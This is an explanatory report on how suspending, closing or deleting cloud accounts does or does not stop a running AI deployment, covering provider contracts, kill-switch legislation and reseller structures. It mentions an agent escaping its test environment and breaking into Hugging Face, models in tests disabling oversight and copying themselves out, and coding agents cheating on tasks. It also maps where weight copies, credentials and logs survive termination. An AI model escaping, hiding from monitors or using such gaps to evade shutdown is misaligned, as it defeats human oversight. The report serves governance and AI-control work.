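# What Terminating a Cloud Account Removes from a Running AI Deployment

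## The parts of a running AI deployment and what a cloud account controls

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computers, storage and network connections. Everything a customer rents is owned and billed through an account, and the provider can cut the customer off by suspending or closing it. If the customer was running an AI system there, the rented machines generally stop, the provider keeps the stored data for weeks or months, and copies held elsewhere are unaffected because they are outside the provider's control. How much of the system is stopped, kept or unaffected depends on how its owner built it.

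Cloud providers usually terminate accounts over unpaid bills or breaches of their terms. A less common reason, an AI system acting outside human control, came up in 2026. That July, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), an OpenAI agent (a program in which an AI model takes actions by itself) got out of its testing environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Calls for a kill switch followed, including a bill in Congress called the AI Kill Switch Act, along with doubts about what such a switch would be. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, called a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial" and a worldwide one "an almost impossible thing to do". A month later Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License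 to Kill AI?*, complained that lawmakers had not made clear what the switch would shut off.

Terminating a cloud account is one of the more practical ways to stop an out-of-control AI. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six escalating responses, from monitoring the AI to cutting the electricity. In the second, the developer and cloud providers disconnect the system from the network and revoke its credentials. Terminating an account goes further because it normally stops the machines too, but it does not affect other customers in the same data centre. Colgan and colleagues expect the second response to fail if the AI holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about. A more basic problem is that the boundaries of an account rarely match those of an AI deployment.

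### What a deployment consists of

An instance is a rented machine, virtual or physical. Instances that run large models contain GPUs, processors first built for graphics that are also good at the arithmetic of neural networks. Each GPU has its own fast memory. One machine that Microsoft rents has eight GPUs with 192 GB of memory each, about 1.5 TB in total. Microsoft says customers can link such machines into clusters of thousands of GPUs.

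A model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has these files can run the model with suitable hardware and software. Before the model can produce outputs, a process called inference, the server copies the weights from disk into GPU memory, where they stay while the model is in service. AMD (2026) calculated the sizes for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights). Its files total about 1.56 TB. On a server with eight GPUs, each GPU loads about 205 GB, slightly more than an eighth of the total, because every GPU needs its own copy of some parts. Kimi K3 selects only 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialised blocks, for each token (a word or part of one), but all of them must stay in memory because the next token may need different experts.

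GPU memory also holds the intermediate results for every text in progress. AMD estimates that these take up about 15 GB on each GPU for a single text of a million tokens. Everything in GPU memory disappears when the machine stops. A restart can reload the weights if a copy is on a disk, but the unfinished work is lost unless the software had saved a checkpoint, a state from which the task can resume.

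An instance can use two kinds of disk. A local disk is inside the physical machine, is quick to read, and generally goes back to the provider with the machine. An attached disk is elsewhere in the data centre and connects to the instance over a network, so it can outlast the instance and be attached to a new one. The customer can take snapshots of an attached disk, which are saved copies of its contents at one moment, and create new disks from them. A snapshot taken while the disk held a model's weights still contains them even if the customer later wipes the disk, and people who count copies of a model tend to forget these snapshots.

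Object storage keeps files in named containers, called buckets, and needs no running instance. It suits weights, checkpoints and training data. The customer can have the provider maintain a replica, a second copy kept in sync with the first, often in another region (a geographic group of data centres that the provider runs largely independently of its other regions). Encryption keys protect both disks and buckets. Destroying the only key to a disk makes its contents unreadable, even though the bytes are still there. A copy that someone has already decrypted and taken elsewhere remains readable without the key.

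Credentials are the passwords, tokens and digital keys that people and programs use to prove they are allowed to do something. The cloud provider issues some of them for use inside the account and can cancel those itself. Others are just stored there, such as a login for a code repository or a key to another company's AI model. These work from any computer until the company that issued them revokes them, so a copy saved elsewhere still works even if termination locks the stored one.

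Network addresses let other computers find the system. The provider usually assigns the numerical address from its pool and takes it back when the account closes. The customer may have registered the domain name with another firm, in which case they can point it at a new machine.

Logs record who did what and when. Some come from the provider's services, and others come from the customer's software and are stored on the same disks as the rest of its data. At AWS, audit trails that a customer set up can keep recording after the account closes, unless the customer deleted them first. This may be the most useful exception for an investigator.

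### The control plane and the machines

Customers create, change and remove nearly all of these parts through the provider's control plane, the systems that direct the machines doing the work. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that to launch an instance, the control plane finds a physical host with room, allocates a network interface, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds the firewall rules. Once running, the instance is part of what AWS calls the data plane, as are reads and writes to its disks and the fetching of files from buckets.

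AWS deliberately separates the control plane from the data plane to protect against outages. The control plane is more complicated and therefore more likely to fail. AWS's *Static stability* explains that when it does, the data plane keeps its existing state and continues to run. Locking a customer out of the control plane therefore does not, by itself, stop the customer's GPUs. The provider must also order the machines to stop.

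Google Cloud lets resellers, which sell its services to their own customers, suspend a customer's billing sub-account. The customer then cannot create new virtual machines but can still use and modify existing ones. An official who heard that the account had been "suspended" could easily but wrongly assume that the AI system was off.

### Suspension, closure and deletion

Suspension usually means something stronger than that. The provider disables the account but keeps its contents so that the owner can get it back. When Google Cloud suspends a project for breaking its rules, it shuts down the workloads and the users lose access. It can also suspend a single user or a billing account, and suspending a billing account shuts down everything attached to it. The nearest equivalent at Microsoft is a "disabled" subscription. According to the 2024 version of Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*,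 Azure takes virtual machines off their hardware, releases temporary network addresses and makes storage read-only, but the owner can still retrieve and delete resources. At AWS, by contrast, neither the customer nor support staff acting for the customer can delete anything in a suspended account.

During a suspension, an account owner who can still read storage may be able to copy the weights, and one who can still delete data can delete evidence. Someone ordering a suspension should therefore ask what the owner can still do, as well as whether the machines are off.

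Closing a cloud account ends its contract and starts a grace period before deletion. At AWS, closing an account serves as notice to terminate the customer agreement. The owner can then sign in only to view old bills and account settings or to contact support, and requests from other accounts that had permission to use the closed account's contents should fail. The owner may be able to reverse the closure until the grace period ends. Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* describes much the same sequence for shutting down a project, but warns that some stored files may be deleted before the grace period ends. According to the 2024 text of Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription*, cancelling a subscription had the same immediate effects as disabling it.

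Deletion destroys the contents, and the customer cannot restore them. It is the only one of the three that removes stored weights. It can also happen without anyone choosing it, because AWS closes suspended accounts that are not reinstated in time and Google marks long-suspended projects for deletion. A regulator who wants the weights preserved as evidence therefore has to request it explicitly.

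Deletion is not always the goal, either. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats a runaway system as contained once it can no longer operate freely, even if it still exists. Suspending an account, with its machines off and its storage locked, roughly achieves this for whatever is inside the account.

### Three arrangements

How much of a deployment a cloud account contains varies a good deal. In the simplest case, a developer rents machines to run its own model. The GPUs, the weights in their memory, the disks, buckets and most of the logs all belong to one account (or a few), and the provider can reach them all. Any copies on the developer's own hardware, at other providers or licensed to other firms are outside the developer's accounts. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a firm licenses a developer's unpublished weights, trains them further and runs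 the result on leased machines. The developer has no operational control over that copy, and closing the developer's cloud account would leave it running.

A customer can also rent GPUs and run weights that anyone may download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* announces the release of the full weights under the company's own licence. Renting a machine to run them takes little skill. DigitalOcean's *Kimi K3 2-bit on 8x MI300X* (2026) offers a disk image that already contains a compressed 861 GB copy, so a server with eight GPUs has the model from its first start. The customer's copy is inside the account, but the public weights and the provider's image are outside it, and another customer can use the image the same day. Termination can therefore take away only what this customer added, such as further training, instructions, private data and the record of the system's work. Running a model also takes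 far less computing power than training it, as Colgan and colleagues note, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it.

In the remaining case, the customer's account holds only the agent software, and the model runs at another company. The software sends the model a description of the task and of what has happened so far, carries out the action the model returns, such as running a command or sending an email, and repeats. The software needs no GPUs, so it can run on a small, cheap instance. The account contains the program, its notes and its credentials, but not the model's weights. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the legal and practical means of halting AI agents, lists the program's server as one place where the deployer or the cloud operator can intervene, and adds that the program can start again elsewhere.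 Restarting requires a copy of the software and a working key to the model, which the company that runs the model can cancel but the cloud provider cannot.

| Part | Developer's own model | Downloadable weights | Model at another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | Inside the account | Inside | Outside |
| Weights | Inside, apart from copies kept or licensed elsewhere | One copy inside, the public copy outside | Outside |
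| Disks, snapshots and buckets | Inside | Inside | Inside, but without the weights |
| Credentials from the provider | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Credentials from other companies | Stored inside, valid anywhere | Stored inside, valid anywhere | Stored inside, valid anywhere; they include the key to the model |
| Logs | Mostly inside | Mostly inside | Actions inside, the model's inputs and outputs also at the other company |

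In all three arrangements, terminating the cloud account does not undo what the system has already done. It does not recall emails the system has sent or close accounts that an agent opened at other companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of, since other people and systems may have already acted on the component's outputs.

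### An example deployment

Suppose a customer has trained a model with one trillion parameters and has not published it. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the weights take up about 1 TB. This size is realistic, since Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 also has a trillion parameters. SGLang's *Kimi K2*, part of the documentation for a program that runs such models, lists it as verified on a type of GPU with 192 GB of memory. The weights can also be stored with fewer bits. AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* reports on successors of the same size at 4 bits per parameter, which halves the weights to roughly 0.5 TB, and two independent copies fit on one server with eight larger GPUs.

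The customer rents four servers, each with eight 192 GB GPUs. One server thus has

8 × 192 GB = 1,536 GB

of GPU memory, enough for a complete copy of the weights with some 536 GB left over for work in progress. Spread evenly, that is 125 GB of weights on each GPU and 67 GB of free space. Every server can therefore run the whole model without the other three, and as long as one of them is up, the model is in service, if at a quarter of the capacity.

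Two of the servers are in one region and two in another. Each server loads the weights from its own attached disk, and the customer keeps one disk snapshot in each region. A storage bucket in the first region holds another copy of the weights, which the provider replicates to a bucket in the second. The customer also keeps one copy in a second account at the same provider and one on a server it owns.

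| Where the weights are | Complete copies | In the main account? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory of the four servers | 4 | Yes |
| Attached disks | 4 | Yes |
| Snapshots, one in each region | 2 | Yes |
| Bucket and its replica | 2 | Yes |
| Second account | 1 | No |
| Customer's own server | 1 | No |

That makes fourteen complete copies, twelve of them in the main account. Only the four in GPU memory are doing any work.

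## Who can order a termination, on what grounds and with how much notice

The owner of a cloud account can usually end it fastest. AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud all let customers leave at any time without giving a reason, although the customer may still owe money. A developer that finds its own AI out of control can stop the machines or close the account without asking anyone. If the owner is unwilling, unreachable or unaware of the problem, the provider can act under its contract with the customer, or a government can act if a law allows it. Providers already have broad contractual powers, but the government powers aimed at AI are mostly still proposals.

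Under Microsoft's March 2019 Online Subscription Agreement, an employer can take over a subscription that someone ordered with a work email address and end that person's access. Microsoft does not have to notify the person. A company under attack from somebody else's AI agent has no comparable power. It can complain to the cloud provider, but it has no contract to enforce, and Google Cloud (2026) expressly denies third parties any benefit from its terms of service.

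### What the contracts allow

The AWS customer agreement, updated on 1 June (AWS, 2026), allows the company to suspend all or part of a customer's service "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS's services or to anyone else, could harm AWS's systems or other customers, could create legal liability, or could be fraudulent. AWS may also suspend service over a serious breach of the agreement, an unpaid bill or a bankruptcy. It must always give notice, but the notice can arrive at the moment the service stops.

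AWS does not have to show that the customer meant harm. Customers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS's own breach was the cause. If an AI agent broke into another company's network from an AWS account, AWS could suspend the account even if the agent's owner had not expected the break-in.

Under Google Cloud's terms, also dated 1 June 2026, Google asks a customer who breaks the acceptable use policy (the rules on what customers may do with the service) to correct the violation, and may suspend the service if the customer has not done so within 24 hours. But Google may suspend immediately to protect its services or other customers, to comply with the law, if it suspects an intruder, or if the customer has breached a separate list of restrictions. That list includes using the service in violation of the acceptable use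 policy, so, read literally, the terms let Google act at once on the same violation that gives the customer 24 hours. A customer could object that this makes the 24-hour rule pointless, but it would be unwise to count on having 24 hours.

Google can suspend a customer to protect its own services, its customers and their users, while AWS can do so to protect any third party. If an AI system on Google's machines attacked a company with no connection to Google, Google would have to rely on its usage rules or a legal duty to suspend the customer. However, Google has more freedom to find out what happened. Its terms allow it to review a customer's data and applications when it investigates a possible violation, while AWS promises to look at customer content only to run its services or to comply with the law or a binding government order.

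Google has since tightened its terms. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' contracts, recorded a version dated 2 September under which Google may terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer cannot cure a serious breach. Previously, the customer always had 30 days to cure one. Customers did not gain the same right against Google. According to a machine-written summary from ConductAtlas, the version of 12 October extends Google's list of restrictions to the use of AI agents. Google may suspend a customer immediately for breaching those restrictions, so it may now do so for misuse of an agent. But Google defines "AI Agent" in separate service terms, so the change may not cover every agent that a customer builds.

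Microsoft's 2019 agreement is the most lenient of the three. Microsoft may suspend a customer that breaks the acceptable use policy or other terms, does not pay, or ignores a claim that it has infringed someone's rights. It may also suspend to prevent unauthorised access to customer data. It must suspend only the smallest necessary part of the service and lift the suspension when the reason has gone. It must also give notice first, unless it reasonably believes that it must act immediately. Customers on trial accounts and other limited offers get no notice.

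| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft, 2019 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension for a security risk | At once, with notice | At once, with reasons on request | After notice, or at once if Microsoft reasonably believes it must |
| Suspension for breaking usage rules | At once, with notice, if the breach is serious or creates a risk | After 24 hours to correct it, or arguably at once | After notice, or at once if Microsoft reasonably believes it must |
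| Suspension for non-payment | At once, with notice | No set notice period | After 30 days' notice |
| Termination without cause | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | No such right over paid subscriptions |
| Termination for breach | After 30 days to fix it, or at once if the customer cannot | After 30 days to fix it, or (since September) at once if the customer cannot | 60 days after an unresolved suspension, or after a third suspension in 12 months |
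| Termination for legal reasons | At once, with notice | At once, with written notice | No separate rule |

### Why providers suspend first

A provider can usually suspend an account faster than it can terminate one, because suspension requires less proof and little or no waiting. To terminate for an ordinary breach, AWS or Google must identify a serious violation, notify the customer and allow 30 days to fix it. AWS can suspend an account if it reasonably believes that the customer's use could cause harm. It can terminate immediately for cause only if it already has grounds to suspend and the customer cannot fix the problem or has left it unfixed for 30 days. A provider can also lift a mistaken suspension, which makes a hasty decision easier to defend.

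Suspension is also better for preserving evidence. AWS promises not to delete a former customer's content for 30 days after the agreement ends, unless AWS terminates for cause or to satisfy a government. If a customer does not resolve a suspension within 60 days, Microsoft may delete the customer's data with no further retention period. An investigator who asks for termination because it sounds more decisive may therefore weaken the provider's obligation to keep the weights and logs.

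The AWS agreement lets AWS terminate immediately to comply with the law "or requests of governmental entities". A request need not be legally binding, so an official with no statutory power over an AI system could ask AWS to cut it off, and AWS could agree without breaching its contract. AWS could also refuse, because the clause does not require it to terminate. The official could not obtain the customer's files just by asking, because AWS has promised not to disclose content to a government unless the law or a binding order requires it.

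### Whose contract, and whose inbox

These are standard terms, and a large customer may have negotiated others. Google Cloud's online terms do not apply to customers who have signed an offline version. Law Insider's *Termination by AWS Clause Samples* reproduces part of an addendum requiring a customer with a spending commitment to pay AWS a "Return Amount" if AWS terminates for cause, so some AWS customers have separate terms at least on the cost of termination. But an AWS customer agreement in a US securities filing has a fee clause almost identical to the public one, which suggests that some companies sign something close to the standard form. Neither document shows whether any large AI developer has negotiated longer notice, though one that rents thousands of GPUs has good reason to ask for it. An official planning a termination should ask the provider which agreement applies before relying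 on a notice period.

Customers may also want to check where the notice will go. Google sends it to an email address the customer has chosen and treats it as received when the email is sent, so the notice period still starts if the address belongs to someone who has left the company. When Google suspends a project for breaking its rules, it emails the project's owners. Customers who buy Microsoft's services through a reseller under the Microsoft Customer Agreement, another of the company's standard contracts, appoint the reseller as their agent for notices. Microsoft may therefore have given proper notice before anyone at the customer hears about it.

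In an AI deployment, an agent with access to the company's email may read the warning before any person does.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The contracts let providers act but rarely require them to. On 23 July, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would create a duty to act, mainly for developers. On 20 October, Frazier was still describing kill switches as something lawmakers wanted.

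The bill applies to a company that operates a covered AI system, or a larger system that incorporates one, and offers that AI to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in total from the technology in the previous calendar year. An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

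The Department of Homeland Security would write rules requiring these companies to be able to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers a risk;
- shut the system down entirely.

The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, cutting its computing power, disabling one capability or moving dependent operations to an earlier version.

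Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after a "covered incident", but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could require any proportionate action, including a shutdown. A covered incident is interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage, concealment by the AI of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or a loss of control. Structured testing does not count. The bill sets no period of advance notice.

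The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records a running system produces about itself), tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to verify this through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or other forensic work. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the petition would fail automatically if it went unanswered for five days. The company could also appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. After notice and a hearing, violating the emergency provisions could cost a company up to $20 million a day, which over 25 days would equal a full year's covered revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

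The duty to preserve the weights is much more compatible with suspending an account than with closing it, because closure starts the countdown to deletion. The bill places that duty on the developer and does not require the cloud provider to keep anything.

### Whether the bill covers a cloud company

The bill probably does not cover a cloud company that only rents out machines, though this is an interpretation, since the definitions do not mention cloud companies. Such a company makes computers available to customers, who operate the AI and offer it to the public. Its income comes from renting hardware, and it would be a stretch to call that revenue "from such technology". The bill also requires a company to be able to stop a covered technology "of such covered entity", which seems to mean the company's own system rather than one a customer runs.

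A cloud provider that rents machines to an AI developer arguably meets two of the three conditions. A data centre full of GPUs running a model could, loosely, be a system that incorporates the model, and a provider whose rent comes largely from one AI developer earns money from that developer's technology. But the provider would also have to be the one making the AI available to a third party, and renting machines to the developer is a poor fit for that. A cloud company that sells access to models through its own hosted service could well meet all three conditions for that part of its business.

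Of the three arrangements described earlier, the bill therefore most clearly covers a large developer running its own model. It could also cover a company that supplies a model to somebody else's agent software. It usually wouldn't cover a small firm that rents GPUs and runs downloaded weights, since few such firms earn $500 million from them. The department could change some of this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technologies by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. In each update it must consider, among other factors, how developers make model weights available.

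If a covered developer ignored an order, the government could fine it or go to court, but the bill doesn't authorize officials to instruct the developer's cloud provider directly. They would have to use another law or ask the provider to act under its contract with the developer.

### The British proposal

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment in the UK Parliament with supporters from several parties. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that they use or deploy. As of 3 June 2026, the House of Commons had not yet considered it.

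The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important network or information system, and that this had created a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale. The AI would also have to be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A model that its developer was still using only internally would seem to fall outside this, however dangerous it was.

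Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. The US bill requires less preparation from the machines' owners. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving a direction. If officials believed an operator was breaking the rules and stepped in themselves, they would have to explain the action in writing as soon as practicable and tell the operator that it could apply to the High Court. The court could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

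Neither proposal specifically addresses terminating a cloud account. Shutting down a whole data centre affects every customer in it. Shutting down one AI system is far less destructive, but the data centre's operator has to know which machines the system is running on, and if the operator rents space or hardware to a cloud company, only the cloud company may know. In practice, a narrow order under the British proposal could well lead to an account being suspended.

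### Two precedents

In June 2026, a US government export directive led Anthropic to disable two major AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Lieu's office wrote that the Department of Commerce had shut the models down because they were so good at hacking, and called the department's reliance on export law awkward. Anthropic, however, disabled the models itself, and no cloud provider had to close an account.

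This worked because Anthropic was identifiable, controlled access to its models and was willing to comply. If the developer had vanished, or a customer had been running a stolen copy, the government would have had to look for whoever owned the machines. Export law has some force with those owners too. Google Cloud may terminate immediately if it reasonably believes that a customer has violated export controls, or that continuing the service would break the law.

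In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models that included rules for operators of large computing clusters, such as cloud companies. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to check who the customer was and what it intended to do. The operator would also have needed to be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were.

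SB 1047's cluster rule is more relevant to cloud termination than anything in the AI Kill Switch Act. It would have required cloud providers to build a way to shut down one customer's AI work, whereas their contracts only permit them to shut it down.

### The argument over emergency powers

Supporters of the US bill point out that no law requires the developers of powerful models to maintain a working ability to intervene, as Lieu's office put it. A company that has never built or practised a shutdown may discover during an emergency that it cannot carry one out. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, added that models in controlled tests had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters backed a guaranteed shutdown capability.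 The poll shows strong support for having that capability, but it is much less informative about whether a particular official should be able to use it.

The objection best supported by the bill's text is that the trigger is unclear. Frazier called it dangerously unclear who would decide on a shutdown and when one would be justified. The bill sets precise thresholds for deaths and damage, but it sets no minimum of harm for "loss of control", which covers any case outside testing in which a covered system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that cheats on a task to make its results look better might qualify. Any order must be proportionate, so a small incident could justify only a small intervention. This helps, but the Secretary would still judge what is small, and the department cannot revise the definition of "covered incident" by rule. Congress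 would do better to add a threshold of harm, as the British amendment does.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an emergency order requires a finding that an incident "has occurred". A credible risk can instead prompt the graduated measures that the department must consider when it writes its rules. If an AI were about to do serious damage but had so far neither disobeyed nor concealed anything, the Secretary might have to wait before issuing an emergency order. Some of the bill's supporters make the trigger sound broader than this. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, described a power to act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe.

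The government could also shut down the wrong system or act on bad evidence. An order would take effect before any independent review, and the first appeal goes to the official who gave it. The bill offers no compensation for a mistaken order. Its defenders can answer that an order that any appeal could suspend would be useless in an emergency, and that a shutdown is reversible if the weights are preserved. Both points are sound for the model, but restoring it does not bring back lost customers. The British proposal shows that a government can act first and still let a court award compensation later.

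A wrongly accused customer does not obviously fare better in a private termination. The AWS agreement excludes liability for lost profits and for the unavailability of the service, and in most cases caps other damages at what the customer paid for the relevant services over the previous 12 months. Google's terms have a similar cap, though the customer at least knows about these limits when it signs.

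Shutting down a widely used model would also hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident, since a hospital, a bank and a software company may all depend on it. The US bill partly addresses this by requiring the developer to notify users and by listing a switch to a backup or an earlier version among the measures to consider, though an earlier version may have the same fault. It mentions the danger to critical infrastructure only as something for the department to consider when writing its general rules. An order from the Secretary has to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't explicitly require the Secretary to weigh the harm the shutdown would do. If the trouble comes from one customer's agents, suspending that customer's account avoids most of this harm, and both the contracts and the bill allow it.

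### What notice costs

Notice mostly protects customers who have done nothing wrong. A company whose password has been stolen can look exactly like an attacker to the provider. With a day's warning, it may be able to change its credentials, remove the intruder and explain what happened. A company with a harmless but badly configured program can fix it. In both cases, users keep their access in the meantime. AWS suspended the social network Parler in January 2021 after little more than a day's warning, and Parler sued.

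A day's notice that helps innocent customers also helps anyone who wants to keep a dangerous model running. They would have ample time to copy a terabyte of weights to another provider, and could also delete logs, create new credentials or move the agent software.

The contracts deal with this by putting most of the waiting period after suspension. AWS can suspend an account at once and then give the customer 30 days to fix the problem before terminating it, and Microsoft allows 60 days. An innocent customer then has time to argue its case before losing its data, although its service is down in the meantime. The arrangement fails if a suspended owner can still read the storage, which was possible for disabled Azure subscriptions in 2024. A provider that suspects an AI system of acting outside human control should therefore lock the storage along with the machines and explain why afterwards.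 If the problem is a spam complaint or a late payment, giving a day's warning does the provider almost no harm.

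## Which accounts, regions and replicas one termination covers

A company that runs AI in the cloud may have one account or thousands. AWS allows 10 accounts in an organisation (a group of accounts under common management) by default, and up to 50,000 for customers who qualify. Whoever orders a termination therefore has to specify whether it applies to a single user, a project, everything on one bill or everything the company owns. Part of the AI system keeps running if the order covers too little, and the company may lose unrelated systems such as payroll if it covers too much.

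### Users, projects and bills

In Google Cloud, machines, disks and buckets belong to projects. Each project has one or more owners and normally a billing account, and a company can group its projects under an organisation. When Google Cloud suspends a user, they lose access to their projects but keep Gmail and Google's other services. In some cases Google disables the person's entire Google account instead.

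When Google suspends a user, it also suspends any project that user alone owns, but a project with another active owner keeps running. Google advises customers to give every project more than one owner, and a project inside an organisation always has the organisation as an owner. In a well-run company, suspending the engineer who deployed a dangerous model would therefore probably not stop the model.

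Suspending the project would stop the deployment. Suspending the billing account would stop every project linked to it, but not projects the company pays for through another billing account. Google describes how it suspends users, projects and billing accounts, but not whole organisations. An official who wants to stop everything a company runs on Google Cloud should therefore ask for a list of its billing accounts.

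Microsoft disables Azure at the subscription level, and blocking a billing account has much less effect there than at Google. According to Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China, a customer with a blocked billing account cannot add or transfer subscriptions, but can keep using existing ones until something else interrupts them, such as an expired payment method. If an official asked both companies to "suspend the billing account", Google could turn off all the customer's machines while those at Microsoft kept running.

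An AWS account holds the machines and data. In an organisation, one management account administers the others, which AWS calls member accounts. AWS may limit a suspension to one service or one of the customer's own users. An order meant to cover an organisation should name every member account, because suspending the management account may not stop the others.

| What the provider acts on | What stops | What can keep running |
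|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud user | That person's access, and any project they alone own | Projects with another active owner |
| Google Cloud project | The project's workloads | The customer's other projects |
| Google Cloud billing account | Everything linked to it | Projects on another billing account |
| Azure subscription | Its virtual machines | The customer's other subscriptions |
| Azure billing account (China documentation) | New subscriptions and transfers | Existing subscriptions, at first |
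| AWS account | The services in that account | Other accounts in the organisation |

### Limits on closing AWS accounts

A customer with a very large AWS organisation cannot close all its member accounts at once. In any 30-day period, AWS lets it close 250 accounts or 20% of the total, whichever is more, up to 1,000. AWS does not raise this limit on request. Some older AWS pages give the percentage as 10%. According to AWS's *Document history for the Account Management User Guide*, AWS corrected its troubleshooting page on 23 June 2026, raising the percentage from 10 to 20 and the minimum limit from 10 accounts to 250.

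Most customers will never reach the limit. For one with 1,000 member accounts, 20% is only 200, so the minimum of 250 applies and the customer needs four batches:

1,000 ÷ 250 = 4 batches, on days 0, 30, 60 and 90.

By the time the last batch closes, the first has reached the end of its 90-day grace period. The management account has to stay open throughout, because AWS lets a customer close it only when no active member accounts remain. The customer could instead remove accounts from the organisation, but someone would still have to close each one separately.

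Even within the limit, closing many accounts can take hours. AWS accepts one closure request every 20 seconds on average, so sending 250 requests takes about 83 minutes. It processes three closures at a time and tells customers, on its *CloseAccount* reference page, to allow a few minutes for each. At three minutes each, 250 closures would take a little over four hours.

An owner in a hurry does better to stop the machines first and close the accounts later. AWS's *Suspended OU* describes how a customer can move accounts into a separate group, block their users from giving commands to AWS and stop whatever is running there. Blocking users does not turn off the machines, so the owner has to do both. AWS does not limit how many accounts a customer can attach a blocking policy to, so this is practical for an organisation of any size.

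The closure limit almost certainly does not bind AWS. AWS said in a blog post that the limit is meant to prevent customers from closing many accounts by accident, and the published rule is about customer requests. The customer agreement's sections on suspension and termination set no maximum number of accounts, and AWS lists accounts "closed at the request of the account holder or by AWS" under the same heading. This does not show how many accounts AWS staff could actually suspend in an hour, so a regulator that may need to know should ask in advance.

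Each account in AWS GovCloud, AWS's separate cloud for US government work, must be paired with an account in the ordinary AWS cloud, and closing the ordinary account with the CloseAccount command closes both. In China, local companies operate AWS's regions, Sinnet in Beijing and NWCD in Ningxia. AWS warns that resources there are subject to the operators' own policies and that closing an account may take longer.

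### Accounts bought through a reseller

Many customers buy cloud services from a reseller. In the distribution programme that AWS described in November 2024, a distributor owns the management account and AWS bills it, while the customer owns the member accounts and holds their root credentials (the master login for each account). Under the "consolidated billing" setting, the distributor sees only usage and invoices unless the customer grants it more access. Under the "all features" setting, it has full control over what the customer's accounts can do and may be able to read the customer's data.

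The setting also determines who can close an account. Under "all features", the distributor can close a customer's account from the management account. Under "consolidated billing", AWS requires someone, normally the customer, to sign in to the account itself with its root credentials. So if the customer is the problem or has disappeared, an official would do better to go to AWS than to the distributor.

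Some distributors instead let customers work in accounts that the distributor owns, so an order that names the AI company might not match any account in AWS's records. A clause in Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses* lets AWS suspend such accounts immediately and notify only the reseller, which must then tell the customer. A distributor may also keep several customers' accounts under one management account, so suspending that whole organisation to stop one AI system could cut off unrelated companies.

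Under Microsoft's *Online transaction risk management guide*, Microsoft may immediately disable a high-risk subscription, and it notifies the reseller. The reseller must then investigate, and must suspend the customer's other subscriptions if it concludes that the customer's account is fraudulent. This rule makes sense for stolen credit cards but works poorly for an AI system that has escaped its owner's control. The owner may be an honest company with a valid contract, in which case the reseller would not be required to suspend the other subscriptions. The reseller could still choose to do so, since Microsoft allows resellers to suspend a customer's Azure resources or subscriptions to deal with a security problem.

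A Google reseller has less control. Suspending a customer's billing sub-account leaves existing virtual machines usable. The reseller can also disable billing for a project to stop the charges, but Google Cloud will not give it access to the project, even if the reseller administers the billing account. To be sure that the machines are off, an official should ask Google to suspend the project.

### Replicas, shared data and copies

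Customers keep replicas in a second region so that a fire or power failure in the first does not destroy their data, but this does not protect them from losing the account. If both replicas belong to the same account, closing it covers both, though it may take effect a few hours later in one region than in the other.

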